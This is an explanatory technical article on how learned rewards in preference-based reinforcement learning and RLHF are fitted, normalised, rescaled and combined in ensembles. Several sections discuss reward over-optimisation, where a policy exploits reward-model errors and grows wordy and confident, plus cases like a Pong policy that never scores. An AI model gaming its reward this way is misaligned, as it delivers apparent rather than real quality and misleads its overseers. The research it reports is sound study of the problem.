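# Reward-Model Ensembles and Reward Normalisation in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning

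## How is a reward learned from comparisons, and what makes the training unstable?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens, and an algorithm adjusts the system being trained (the policy) to collect as much reward as it can. This works well for a game that keeps score but much less well for scrambling an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). It is hard to express a well-scrambled egg as a function of a robot's sensors, but most people who watch two attempts can say which went better. The method therefore trains a second neural network, the reward model, to give higher numbers to the behaviour that people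 prefer, and the policy trains on those numbers. For language models, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In preference-based reinforcement learning, developers often shift and rescale the learned reward before the policy trains on it (reward normalisation). Some also fit several reward models and combine their scores (a reward-model ensemble). Christiano and colleagues already did both. Developers use these techniques because of how the reward model learns and what happens when a policy trains extensively on its scores.

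### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games. The policy acts in the environment while the system records its behaviour and shows a person pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The person marks one clip as better, calls them equal, or says that they cannot be compared, in which case the system discards the pair. The reward model trains on all the comparisons gathered so far, while a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the total reward that the model predicts. As the policy changes, the person compares clips of its new behaviour. All of these processes run at the same time.

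The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and made 700 comparisons per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. Human labels were usually slightly less effective than the same number of simulated labels, which the researchers computed from the task's true reward, but each human-label curve came from a single run. The researchers also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no predefined reward function, using 900 comparisons they made themselves in under an hour.

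*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by people. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt; nine ranked responses give 36 pairs. After fitting a reward model to these pairs, the researchers had the policy write responses to further prompts. The reward model gave each whole response one score, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, made high-scoring responses more likely.

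In the control and Atari work, the reward model keeps training on new comparisons while the policy trains. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used the same pattern, with 500 labels at the start and up to 6,300 more spread over the run. Most language-model work instead fits the reward model once and then freezes it. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model and training the policy indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from the earlier, imitation-trained policies.

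### From comparisons to scores

The link between a score and a choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 that resembles the Elo system for chess players. For clips, one first adds up the predicted reward over all the steps of each clip. Call the sums R(A) and R(B). Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])).

For language models, a single score r(x, y) for response y to prompt x replaces the sum. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is the same logistic function of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

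Fitting the network means choosing parameters that make people's actual choices probable. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice; for a tie, it is the average of the losses for the two possible choices. Suppose clip A has predicted rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three steps, and clip B has 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The sums, 1.5 and 0.5, differ by 1, so the model gives A a probability of 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. In the second case, the next training step brings the two sums closer together.

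People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This changes a predicted probability of 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71 and keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95. Without a limit like this, one careless click on a pair with an obvious answer would produce a very large loss.

Label noise includes both labellers' mistakes and their genuine differences of opinion. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) gives a typical range of 60–75%. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this disagreement. If people split 73 to 27 between two options, the correct difference in reward is about 1. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of that difference more precise, but the next person's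 answer remains uncertain.

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of uncertainty that more data could remove. If a simulated robot starts to move on its back, and no comparison ever covered such movement, the reward model still outputs a reward, which may be badly wrong. Disagreement in an ensemble is supposed to track only this kind of uncertainty. Five reward models with plenty of data on an evenly split pair should all predict 50%, even though the next label is unpredictable. But they can disagree about the unfamiliar movement because nothing in the data forces their predictions to match.

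### A moving reward with no fixed scale

As the reward model keeps training, the reward for the same behaviour changes, and the algorithm's estimates of each action's long-run value go out of date. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, because these work better with a changing reward. In Atari they also trained the reward model for 200 passes before the policy started, so that the policy would not get stuck in bad behaviour learned from an untrained model. Ibarz and colleagues used an algorithm that learns from stored past experience. They stored this experience without rewards and computed the rewards afresh with the current reward model.

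Freezing the reward model removes the drift but brings back a worse problem, because the model must then evaluate behaviour that its early training clips did not cover. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all comparisons at the start of training, using simulated labels, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on without end.

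The learned scores also have no natural zero or scale, because comparisons concern differences between scores. The policy's learning algorithm, however, has settings that suit rewards of a certain size. Ibarz and colleagues call deep reinforcement learning "very sensitive to the reward scale", and they found the size of the normalised reward important for stable training.

### A policy that exploits the reward model's errors

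Even a frozen, well-scaled reward model is wrong about some responses. A policy trained on its scores will drift towards the responses it overrates, because those score highest. The learned reward then keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from an online course on the method, describes the usual pattern, in which training reward climbs steadily while separate evaluations peak and then decline, and the answers become wordy and confident without being more helpful.

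The standard brake is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of its starting model, in units called nats. During training the policy receives

r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the current policy, π₀ the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a response that has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.3 from its score. The penalty and the score have to be in comparable units for this to work: if all score differences double, the same β restrains the policy half as much.

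Best-of-n sampling optimises against the reward model without training the policy. It draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The usual formula for its KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, depends only on n and gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With a single reward model, only the order of the scores matters, so their offset and scale have no effect. Best-of-n is therefore useful for studying over-optimisation separately from the scaling problem.

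Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive because it requires fresh human judgements at every stage of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against a proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Over-optimisation appears as a gap between the proxy and gold score curves.

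Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n the peak is at d = a/(2b), so halving b doubles the distance at which the gold score starts to fall. Larger proxies had smaller b. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty acted like stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

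Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data, because independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy's score would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it. If that noise had the same variance as the gold score, on average half of any gain in proxy score would be real. On unfamiliar responses, however, a proxy may go wrong in a consistent direction. For example, it may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of the answers it trained on, and keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Label noise cannot explain the fall in this experiment, because the labels had none. Some of the error may also come from proxies too small to represent the gold model's preferences, which more data would not fix.

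New comparisons should help the proxy score unfamiliar responses. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, refitting the proxy before each one, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a gold score b·d·ln k higher than fitting it only once. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same across stages, and Gao and colleagues did not test it experimentally.

More comparisons also help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of ln M, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, ln M fits about as well, so the slow growth is better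 established than its exact form. Their theory suggests that the allowed KL divergence should grow only logarithmically with M. The trend held, with a slightly looser fit, when they drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score.

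As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the gold-model design behind all of these results does not capture any gap between the labels and what people want. One reward model may also resemble another more than it resembles a person, which would make the gold model's labels easier for the proxies to learn than human labels. Coste and colleagues moved the design a little closer to practice by reversing 25% of the labels.

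Normalisation sets the zero and scale that comparisons leave undetermined. It keeps the size of the reward steady while a reward model retrains, though the relative scores of particular behaviours can still change. Shifting all scores by a constant or multiplying them by a positive number does not change their order, so a response that the reward model wrongly ranks first stays first. Ensembles are meant to reduce this kind of error. If several reward models learn from the same comparisons but start from different random seeds, one may give a lower score to a response that another overrates, and a cautious rule for combining the scores can then withhold the reward, but this does not correct errors that all the models share.

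## What do comparisons leave undetermined about the reward?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted choice between two clips depends only on the difference between their summed rewards. If both clips last k steps, adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises both sums by kc, and

[R(A) + kc] − [R(B) + kc] = R(A) − R(B).

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step does not change the predicted preferences between equal-length clips, so the loss stays the same too. Collecting more of these comparisons therefore does not help to find c. The value of c that a trained network ends up with depends on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights.

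Comparisons leave the reward even less determined for language models, because people only compare responses to the same prompt. Adding any function of the prompt, C(x), to the reward r(x, y) changes no predicted preference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions that differ in this way equivalent, and note that rankings of several responses leave the same freedom. One reward model might score every answer to a cookery question near 8 and every answer to a tax question near −3, while another scores them all near 0, and the two could still agree on every comparison. A higher score on one prompt than on another is therefore not evidence of a better answer.

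In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) constrain the reward's offset on each prompt by adding a small penalty on the square of r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂) for each training pair, so training favours scores that sum to roughly zero. They need this because they combine several reward models, which could otherwise have different offsets on the same prompt. A reward model trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually accurate, does not have this problem.

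### When the offset changes the best behaviour

Adding a constant offset c to the reward at each step doesn't change which policy is best if every episode (one run of the task from start to finish) has the same length, because every policy's total over T steps rises by Tc. The offset can change which policy is best when the policy's behaviour affects when the episode ends. Reinforcement-learning algorithms normally count the reward after the end as zero, so the offset changes the value of continuing compared with stopping.

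Frye and Feige (2019) give an example in *PARENTING* of a small grid world where a box stands between an agent and its goal. A five-step route pushes the box into a corner, from which nothing can move it. A seven-step route avoids this damage. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for irreversible damage and 0 otherwise.

| Route | Steps | Total reward | Total after subtracting 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
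| Safe | 7 | +1 | −6 |
| Unsafe | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The safe route earns more under the original reward and the unsafe route earns more under the shifted one, yet both rewards predict the same choices between clips of equal length. For a general offset c, the safe route totals 1 + 7c and the unsafe route totals 5c, so the safe route earns more only if c is above −0.5. If c is positive and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the agent can always collect more by wandering than by finishing. The offset therefore has to lie between −0.5 and 0, a range that depends on the layout of this grid.

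Frye and Feige use the example, a calculation rather than an experiment, to argue for training the policy directly on preferences. Developers could tune the mean reward by trial and error, but they would have to repeat this for every task, and some settings they tried could produce dangerous behaviour.

Experimental evidence comes from imitation learning, where a network trained to tell an expert's behaviour from the policy's provides the reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested a common version in which the reward is never negative, using an untrained network that gave about 0.69 at every step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the policy still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright was enough to keep collecting reward. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block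 quickly, the same form of reward failed completely, even after training on 600 expert demonstrations.

The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning algorithms, warns that a system can solve two popular test tasks by learning only the sign of the reward. CartPole ends when a pole falls over, so a constant positive reward is enough to solve it. MountainCar ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so a constant negative reward is enough. An algorithm whose rewards happen to have the right sign can therefore look much better than it is. By default, the library stops with an error if someone tries to train a preference-based algorithm on variable-length episodes.

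Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes because an episode that ends when the robot falls gives the policy information about the task that no person supplied. They replaced such endings with a penalty in the task's true reward, and the system had to learn that penalty from comparisons. In Atari, they hid lost lives and game endings from the policy, so that play became one continuous episode. Removing early endings also made the reward's offset harmless, so they could set the mean reward to zero without encouraging the robot to prolong or end an episode.

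This problem mostly doesn't arise with language models, because the reward model usually gives one score to the whole response. An offset therefore adds the same amount to a short response and a long one. If every word received a separate reward, the total added by the offset would depend on the response's length.

### Could other comparisons settle the offset?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that unlimited comparisons between clips of every length would determine the reward of every possible step, if people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. These comparisons include a single step against an empty clip, whose total reward is zero. If people choose the step 73% of the time, its reward must be 1. It is hard to see how a labeller would answer such a question. *Influencing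 Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a more practical remedy, which reduced the offset problem by adding certain pairs of clips to the human data, with labels computed from the true reward.

Comparing only whole episodes leaves undetermined both a constant and how reward is divided among the steps. For example, one reward model may give 1 for opening a door, while another gives 1 for picking up the key, 0 for opening the door and −1 for ending the episode with the key unused. Both give every episode the same total. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons cannot distinguish rewards that differ in this way. The best policy is the same under both, so the ambiguity does harm only if it slows learning, and it can also help. With 1,400 simulated labels, Christiano and colleagues' robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because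 the learned reward model rewarded useful behaviour earlier.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question the assumption that people judge a clip by its summed reward. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, a two-step clip in which the agent moves toward the goal and one in which it moves away both total −2. The usual model therefore predicts an even split, although most people would probably choose the first. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one available.

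Regret depends on what the agent can still achieve after the clip ends. If adding a constant to the reward at every step makes longer routes more or less attractive, it therefore changes the predicted choices, even between clips of equal length. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of regret-based preferences determines a reward with the same best policies as the true one. In their grid-world task, regret also predicted human choices better than summed reward did. However, the model assumes that people can recognise the best action, which is less likely in an unfamiliar field. It also requires the best achievable future reward, which the researchers had to approximate.

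### Where the scale comes from

Unlike shifting the reward, multiplying it changes the predicted probabilities. Doubling the reward gap between two clips from 1 to 2 raises the predicted preference for the higher-reward clip from 73% to 88%. Only a gap of 1 fits a 73–27 split, so the data seem to determine the reward's scale.

But this relies on an assumption about human error. Suppose the probability of choosing A over B is the logistic function of α × [R(A) − R(B)], where α measures how reliably people choose the better option. The data determine only the product of α and the reward difference, so doubling every reward and halving α leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each labeller a separate α and shows that one common multiplier is still undetermined, even when the labellers judge some of the same pairs. The usual formula sets α to 1, which amounts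 to choosing a unit of reward.

The fitted scale therefore depends partly on how consistently the labellers answer. If a careful group splits 73 to 27 over a pair of responses, the fitted gap is 1.0, but if a careless group splits 60 to 40 over the same pair, the gap is 0.4, though the responses are no closer in quality. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random also stretches large gaps more than small ones. It raises the fitted gap from 2.2 to 2.8 for a pair on which 90% of people agree, but only from 1.0 to 1.1 for a 73% majority.

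Noisy comparisons can contain more information about the reward than perfect ones. As Skalse and colleagues explain, Bradley–Terry errors become rarer as the difference in reward between two options grows, so the error rate indicates the size of that difference. If people never make mistakes, their choices show only how the options rank, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number preserves that ranking. Even the relative sizes of the differences can be lost. Suppose an episode has three possible outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 3. An even chance of the worst and best outcomes averages 1.5, which is better than a certain 1. Rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 give the same ranking of outcomes, but the gamble then averages only 0.75, which is worse than a certain 1. Skalse and colleagues warn that the extra information from noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited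 data.

Simulated labels often contain no errors, so a reward model can put every training pair in the right order. Once it does, multiplying all its scores by a number above 1 lowers the loss further. Widening the gap between two scores from 1 to 2 cuts that pair's loss from 0.31 to 0.13, and widening it to 10 cuts the loss to 0.00005. No finite scale minimises the loss, but each increase lowers it by less, so the scale grows more and more slowly and its final value depends on when training stops.

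Human labels can have the same effect. If each pair has only one label, a large network may fit every label, even where a second person would have chosen differently. Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, helps to limit the scale. Christiano and colleagues adjusted its strength during training to keep the loss on held-out comparisons within a set range relative to the training loss. Adjusting regularisation to prevent overfitting can therefore also change the size of the rewards that the policy receives.

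### Why doubling the reward is the same as halving β

If a policy simply maximised its expected reward, the scale would not affect which policy is best. In RLHF, however, the policy maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known solution to this problem:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, one can rewrite the objective for any policy π as

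β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

Only the second part depends on π. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the best choice.

Adding C(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator for every response and Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β), so the factor cancels. The reward's scale does not cancel, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β because r and β enter only through r/β.

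Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely at the start:

| Rewards | β | Odds for the better response | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 2 and 0 | 0.5 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 6 and 5 | 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

Doubling the rewards also raises the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.60 nats. With β = 1, the better response would have a probability of 73%, the same as the share of labellers who prefer it. With β = 0.1, the odds would be about 22,000 to 1, so the policy would almost always choose a response that only a modest majority of labellers prefer. A value of β copied from another project may therefore have a very different effect if the two reward models have different scales.

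The formula describes the best policy, but an offset can still make that policy harder to reach. A policy-gradient algorithm changes the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. Consider the same two responses, and let the policy's only parameter be the log-odds of the better one. With rewards of 1 and 0, sampling the better response moves the parameter by 0.5 times the learning rate, and sampling the worse one does not move it. With rewards of 6 and 5, the moves are +3 and −2.5. The average is 0.25 in both cases, but the updates vary much more in the second. Subtracting the average reward first makes every move 0.25. Rafailov and colleagues describe centring the rewards for each prompt as a way to reduce variance.

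### Which parts of the algorithm react to scale

The KL penalty is only one of several scale-sensitive parts of a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Part of the algorithm | Effect of doubling every reward |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | Its weight relative to the reward halves. |
| Entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied actions | Its relative weight halves, so the policy explores less. |
| Policy gradient | Updates double, as if the learning rate had doubled. |
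| Value loss, the squared error of a network that predicts future reward | Once the predictions have doubled too, the same relative error gives four times the loss. |
| Gradient clipping, a limit on the size of an update | More updates reach the limit. |
| Reward clipping, a limit on each reward | More rewards reach the limit, and differences beyond it disappear. |

The value loss matters most when the policy and the value network share layers, because its gradients can then outweigh the policy's. Reward clipping can change which behaviour is best. With a limit of 1, rewards of 0.6 and 0.9 remain distinct, but doubling them gives 1.2 and 1.8, which are both clipped to 1. Adding a large offset has the same effect. Clipping is standard for the true rewards in Atari, but Christiano and colleagues considered it unsuitable for their robot tasks, where the relative sizes of rewards matter.

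Some algorithms are less sensitive to the scale of the reward. For the robots, Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy's behaviour. Doubling the rewards therefore barely changes the size of an update, though it still weakens the entropy bonus relative to the rewards.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, partly compensates for changes in reward scale. It divides each parameter's average gradient by the recent typical size of that gradient, so if every gradient doubles, the steps stay about the same size. But Adam works on the sum of the reward and KL-penalty gradients. If the reward pushes a parameter by +1 and the penalty pushes it by −1.5, the sum is −0.5 and the parameter falls. If the rewards double, the sum becomes +0.5 and the parameter rises. Adam's rescaling cannot reverse this change of direction or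 recover differences that reward clipping has removed. Its estimate of the typical gradient size also lags, so when retraining the reward model suddenly changes the scale, the steps are the wrong size for a while.

Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari policies with Adam and still fixed the scale of the reward. They note that they could have adjusted the learning rates and entropy bonus instead, but a fixed scale let them keep the settings they used for the games' real rewards.

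## How are learned rewards shifted and rescaled, and does it change the results?

Developers usually normalise learned rewards by standardising them. They subtract a mean m and divide by a standard deviation s, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean. Multiplying by a chosen number c then sets the final standard deviation:

normalised reward = c · (r − m) / s.

Normalising rewards with fixed m and s changes only their offset and scale. Published systems differ in which rewards they average and how often they recompute m and s.

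### Fixed statistics and bounded outputs

Christiano and colleagues normalise their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, and Ibarz and colleagues do the same with a single reward model. Three OpenAI papers on language models instead normalise rewards using responses that exist before reinforcement learning starts: *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019), *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) and the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues. PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method for simulated robots that much later work builds on, keeps rewards between −1 and 1 by ending its reward model in a hyperbolic tangent (tanh), and uses no averages.

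| Recipe | Target | Data behind the statistics | When computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Not specified | Not specified |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Mean 0, standard deviation 0.05 | Not specified | Not specified |
| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari | Mean 0, standard deviation 0.05 | All labelled clips so far | Every 100,000 agent steps |
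| Ziegler and colleagues | Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Responses from the starting model | After fitting the reward model |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Mean 0 | Human-written reference summaries | After fitting the reward model |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Mean 0 | Labellers' demonstration answers | Before reinforcement learning |
| PEBBLE | Range from −1 to 1 | None | Not needed |

A standard deviation of 0.05 is close to what an Atari game can produce, because the standard set-up clips rewards to between −1 and 1 and most steps bring no reward. If a game gives a reward of 1 on one step in 400, its rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05. For the robots, Christiano and colleagues retuned only the entropy bonus, because they expected a changing reward to leave the policy exploring too little. They set it to 0.01 for every task except a swimming robot, where they used 0.001.

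Ibarz and colleagues compute their normalisation statistics from a small and rather old sample of behaviour. A full run lasts 50 million agent steps, but 6,800 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover at most 340,000 of them. Labelling also slows during the run, and their schedule implies that about three-quarters of the comparisons date from the first half. If the policy improves, its current rewards will therefore average above zero. In some runs they also added 1,000 automatic comparisons that ranked expert play above the early policy's play. Expert clips should raise the mean, so the same behaviour by the policy gets a lower normalised reward. None of this changes which policy is best, because their games run as one continuous episode.

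They also limit the size of the rewards before normalising them. The reward model's training loss includes a penalty proportional to the square of each predicted reward, which pulls the predictions towards zero.

When a language model's rewards are centred on reference responses, zero roughly corresponds to the average score of a human-written answer. But centring subtracts the same amount from every score, so it doesn't remove differences between prompts. In the earlier example, the reward model scores cookery answers near 8 and tax answers near −3. If the reference set contains equal numbers of both, centring moves these scores to about 5.5 and −5.5.

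A constant shift cannot change the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, though it can affect the start of training. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open-source training library, recommends initialising the value network with the reward model's weights. If developers also copy the final layer but subtract the mean outside the network, the value network's first predictions are off by that mean. They can avoid this by building the shift into the reward model before copying it.

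The offset matters more when developers mix learned scores with fixed ones. Suppose a response cut off at the length limit gets a fixed reward of −1. If ordinary responses score about −3, the policy earns more by never finishing. Once centring moves the ordinary scores to about 0, the same −1 is a penalty. *VinePPO* (2024) reports that giving −1 to cut-off responses did not improve performance in an experiment where the scale was already clear, with correct answers earning 1 and incorrect ones 0.

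PEBBLE's tanh limits the reward at each step to between −1 and 1 but does not fix its mean or standard deviation. One reward model may give rewards of 0.8 to 0.9 everywhere, and another −0.1 to 0.1. Preference predictions can still be very confident, because the summed rewards of two 50-step clips can differ by up to 100. However, tanh shrinks differences near the ends of its range, so raw outputs of 2 and 3 become 0.964 and 0.995.

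In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) combine a bounded output with standardisation. Their reward is the sum of a rough "prior" reward, such as one written by a programmer, and a learned correction between −1 and 1. They standardise the prior, using statistics gathered during training, so that the two parts are similar in size. The correction can therefore reverse the order of two steps whose prior rewards differ by less than two standard deviations. Without standardisation, the correction would have little effect on a prior with large values, such as distances in millimetres.

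In one test, Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the prior. A policy trained on the reversed prior alone failed, but training on the combined reward still led to 100% success. They also tested each part of the reward alone, but not the sum without standardisation, so their results do not show how much the rescaling contributes.

### Statistics that update with every batch

Fixed statistics go out of date when the reward model or the policy changes. A common alternative is to update them with every batch of rewards. The algorithm below stores only a count n, a mean m and a sum of squared deviations q, so it can discard the old rewards. L is the clipping limit, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

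```
n = 0;  m = 0;  q = 0

for each batch of rewards r[1], ..., r[k]:
    batch_mean = average of the batch
    batch_q    = sum of (r[i] − batch_mean)²
    gap        = batch_mean − m
    total      = n + k

    m = m + gap · k / total
    q = q + batch_q + gap² · n · k / total
    n = total
    s = square root of (q / n)

    for each i:
        z[i] = (r[i] − m) / (s + ε)
        z[i] = −L if z[i] < −L,  L if z[i] > L

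    train the policy on z[1], ..., z[k]
```

The gap² term accounts for the distance between the old mean and the new batch's mean. Without it, s would be too small whenever the average reward changes. Clipping keeps one extreme score from dominating an update.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes a variant called reward scaling, which divides each reward by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum. Each step multiplies the previous sum by the discount factor γ and adds the new reward. This keeps the size of long-run totals steady, whereas ordinary standardisation steadies the size of single rewards. With γ = 0.99, the sum's standard deviation is about 7 times that of the rewards if they vary independently from step to step, and approaches 100 times if each reward persists for a long time. Reward scaling does not subtract the mean, so it never turns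 a positive reward into a negative one.

Running statistics can lag behind the policy. Suppose the first million rewards had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the policy then improves until its rewards average 3, with the same spread. After another 100,000 rewards, the running mean m has reached only 0.27 and the running standard deviation s has risen to 1.32, so the new rewards average about 2.1 after normalisation. With a clipping limit of 2, more than half of them are clipped to the same value, so good and very good behaviour can receive the same reward. Giving recent batches more weight shortens the lag, but it also makes the reward more sensitive to random variation between batches. If each new batch counts for 1% of the mean, old data loses half its influence after 69 batches.

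Changing the mean also makes the value network's predictions wrong. Suppose recomputing m lowers every reward by 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, the long-run value of every state in a continuing task falls by 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, although the task is unchanged. That drop is 20 times the standard deviation of a single reward in Ibarz and colleagues' system.

Their value network would need a long time to adjust to the change. It learns from one-step or three-step targets computed with a copy of itself, which the system replaces every 8,000 steps. After k copies, its predictions can have covered a share 1 − 0.99^k of the change with one-step targets and 1 − 0.99^(3k) with three-step targets. With 12 copies between normalisations, these shares are about 11% and 30%.

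This does no harm if the predictions for all actions are wrong by the same amount, because the policy simply takes the action with the highest predicted value. But a network corrects its predictions for some situations sooner than for others. After the rewards fall, the policy may for a time prefer actions that lead to situations with outdated, overly high values. One can avoid this by converting the old predictions directly. If the old statistics are m and s, the new ones m′ and s′, and c = 1, the converted value in a continuing task is

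V′ = [s · V + (m − m′) / (1 − γ)] / s′.

The conversion handles a change in the statistics. It cannot handle a retrained reward model that now ranks behaviours differently.

Dividing by s causes trouble when the rewards are nearly equal. A batch of scores 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 standardises to 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, exactly like a batch of 3, 1, 1 and −1. If the differences of 0.01 come from errors in the reward model, the policy learns from them as strongly as it would from real differences in reward. The usual ε does little to prevent this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook whose code standardises advantages in this way, ε is 10⁻⁸, which matters only when s is practically zero. Setting a sensible minimum for s works better.

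An untrained reward model has the same problem, because normalisation stretches its small random outputs to full size. Before their reward model has learned anything, Ibarz and colleagues train the policy mainly by imitating expert play, and they treat the random rewards in this phase as harmless noise.

A shrinking s also weakens the KL penalty if developers add the penalty after normalising the score. When s falls from 1 to 0.25, the effect is the same as cutting β to a quarter of its value. This can happen late in training, when the policy has moved furthest from the behaviour the reward model was trained on and the reward model's scores are least reliable.

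### What the comparisons measured

Ibarz and colleagues say from experience that the reward scale is important for stable training. They chose a scale of 0.05 empirically but report no results for other values. Their algorithm is likely to be sensitive to the scale because its imitation loss penalises the value network unless the expert's action has a value at least 1 higher than every other action. If all rewards double, that margin becomes half as large relative to the differences in reward. They also tried an algorithm that predicts the distribution of future reward instead of its average, which should make the scale matter less, but could not get it to train stably.

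None of the six changes that Christiano and colleagues tested removes normalisation, but one shows that scale can matter when fitting the reward model. They trained the reward model to predict the true total reward of each clip instead of learning from comparisons. On the robot tasks this worked much worse, probably because the size of the true reward varies so much. In Atari, where they clipped the rewards, neither method was consistently better. The policy's rewards were normalised in both cases, so this is evidence about the labels rather than about normalising the policy's rewards.

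*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* compared PPO with and without reward scaling on language models and found consistent patterns in the training curves either way. It contrasts this with Engstrom and colleagues' earlier finding that reward scaling was important for PPO on simulated robots. The two results could both hold, because a robot collects rewards of varying size over hundreds of steps, while a language model usually gets one score per response, from a frozen reward model whose scale does not change.

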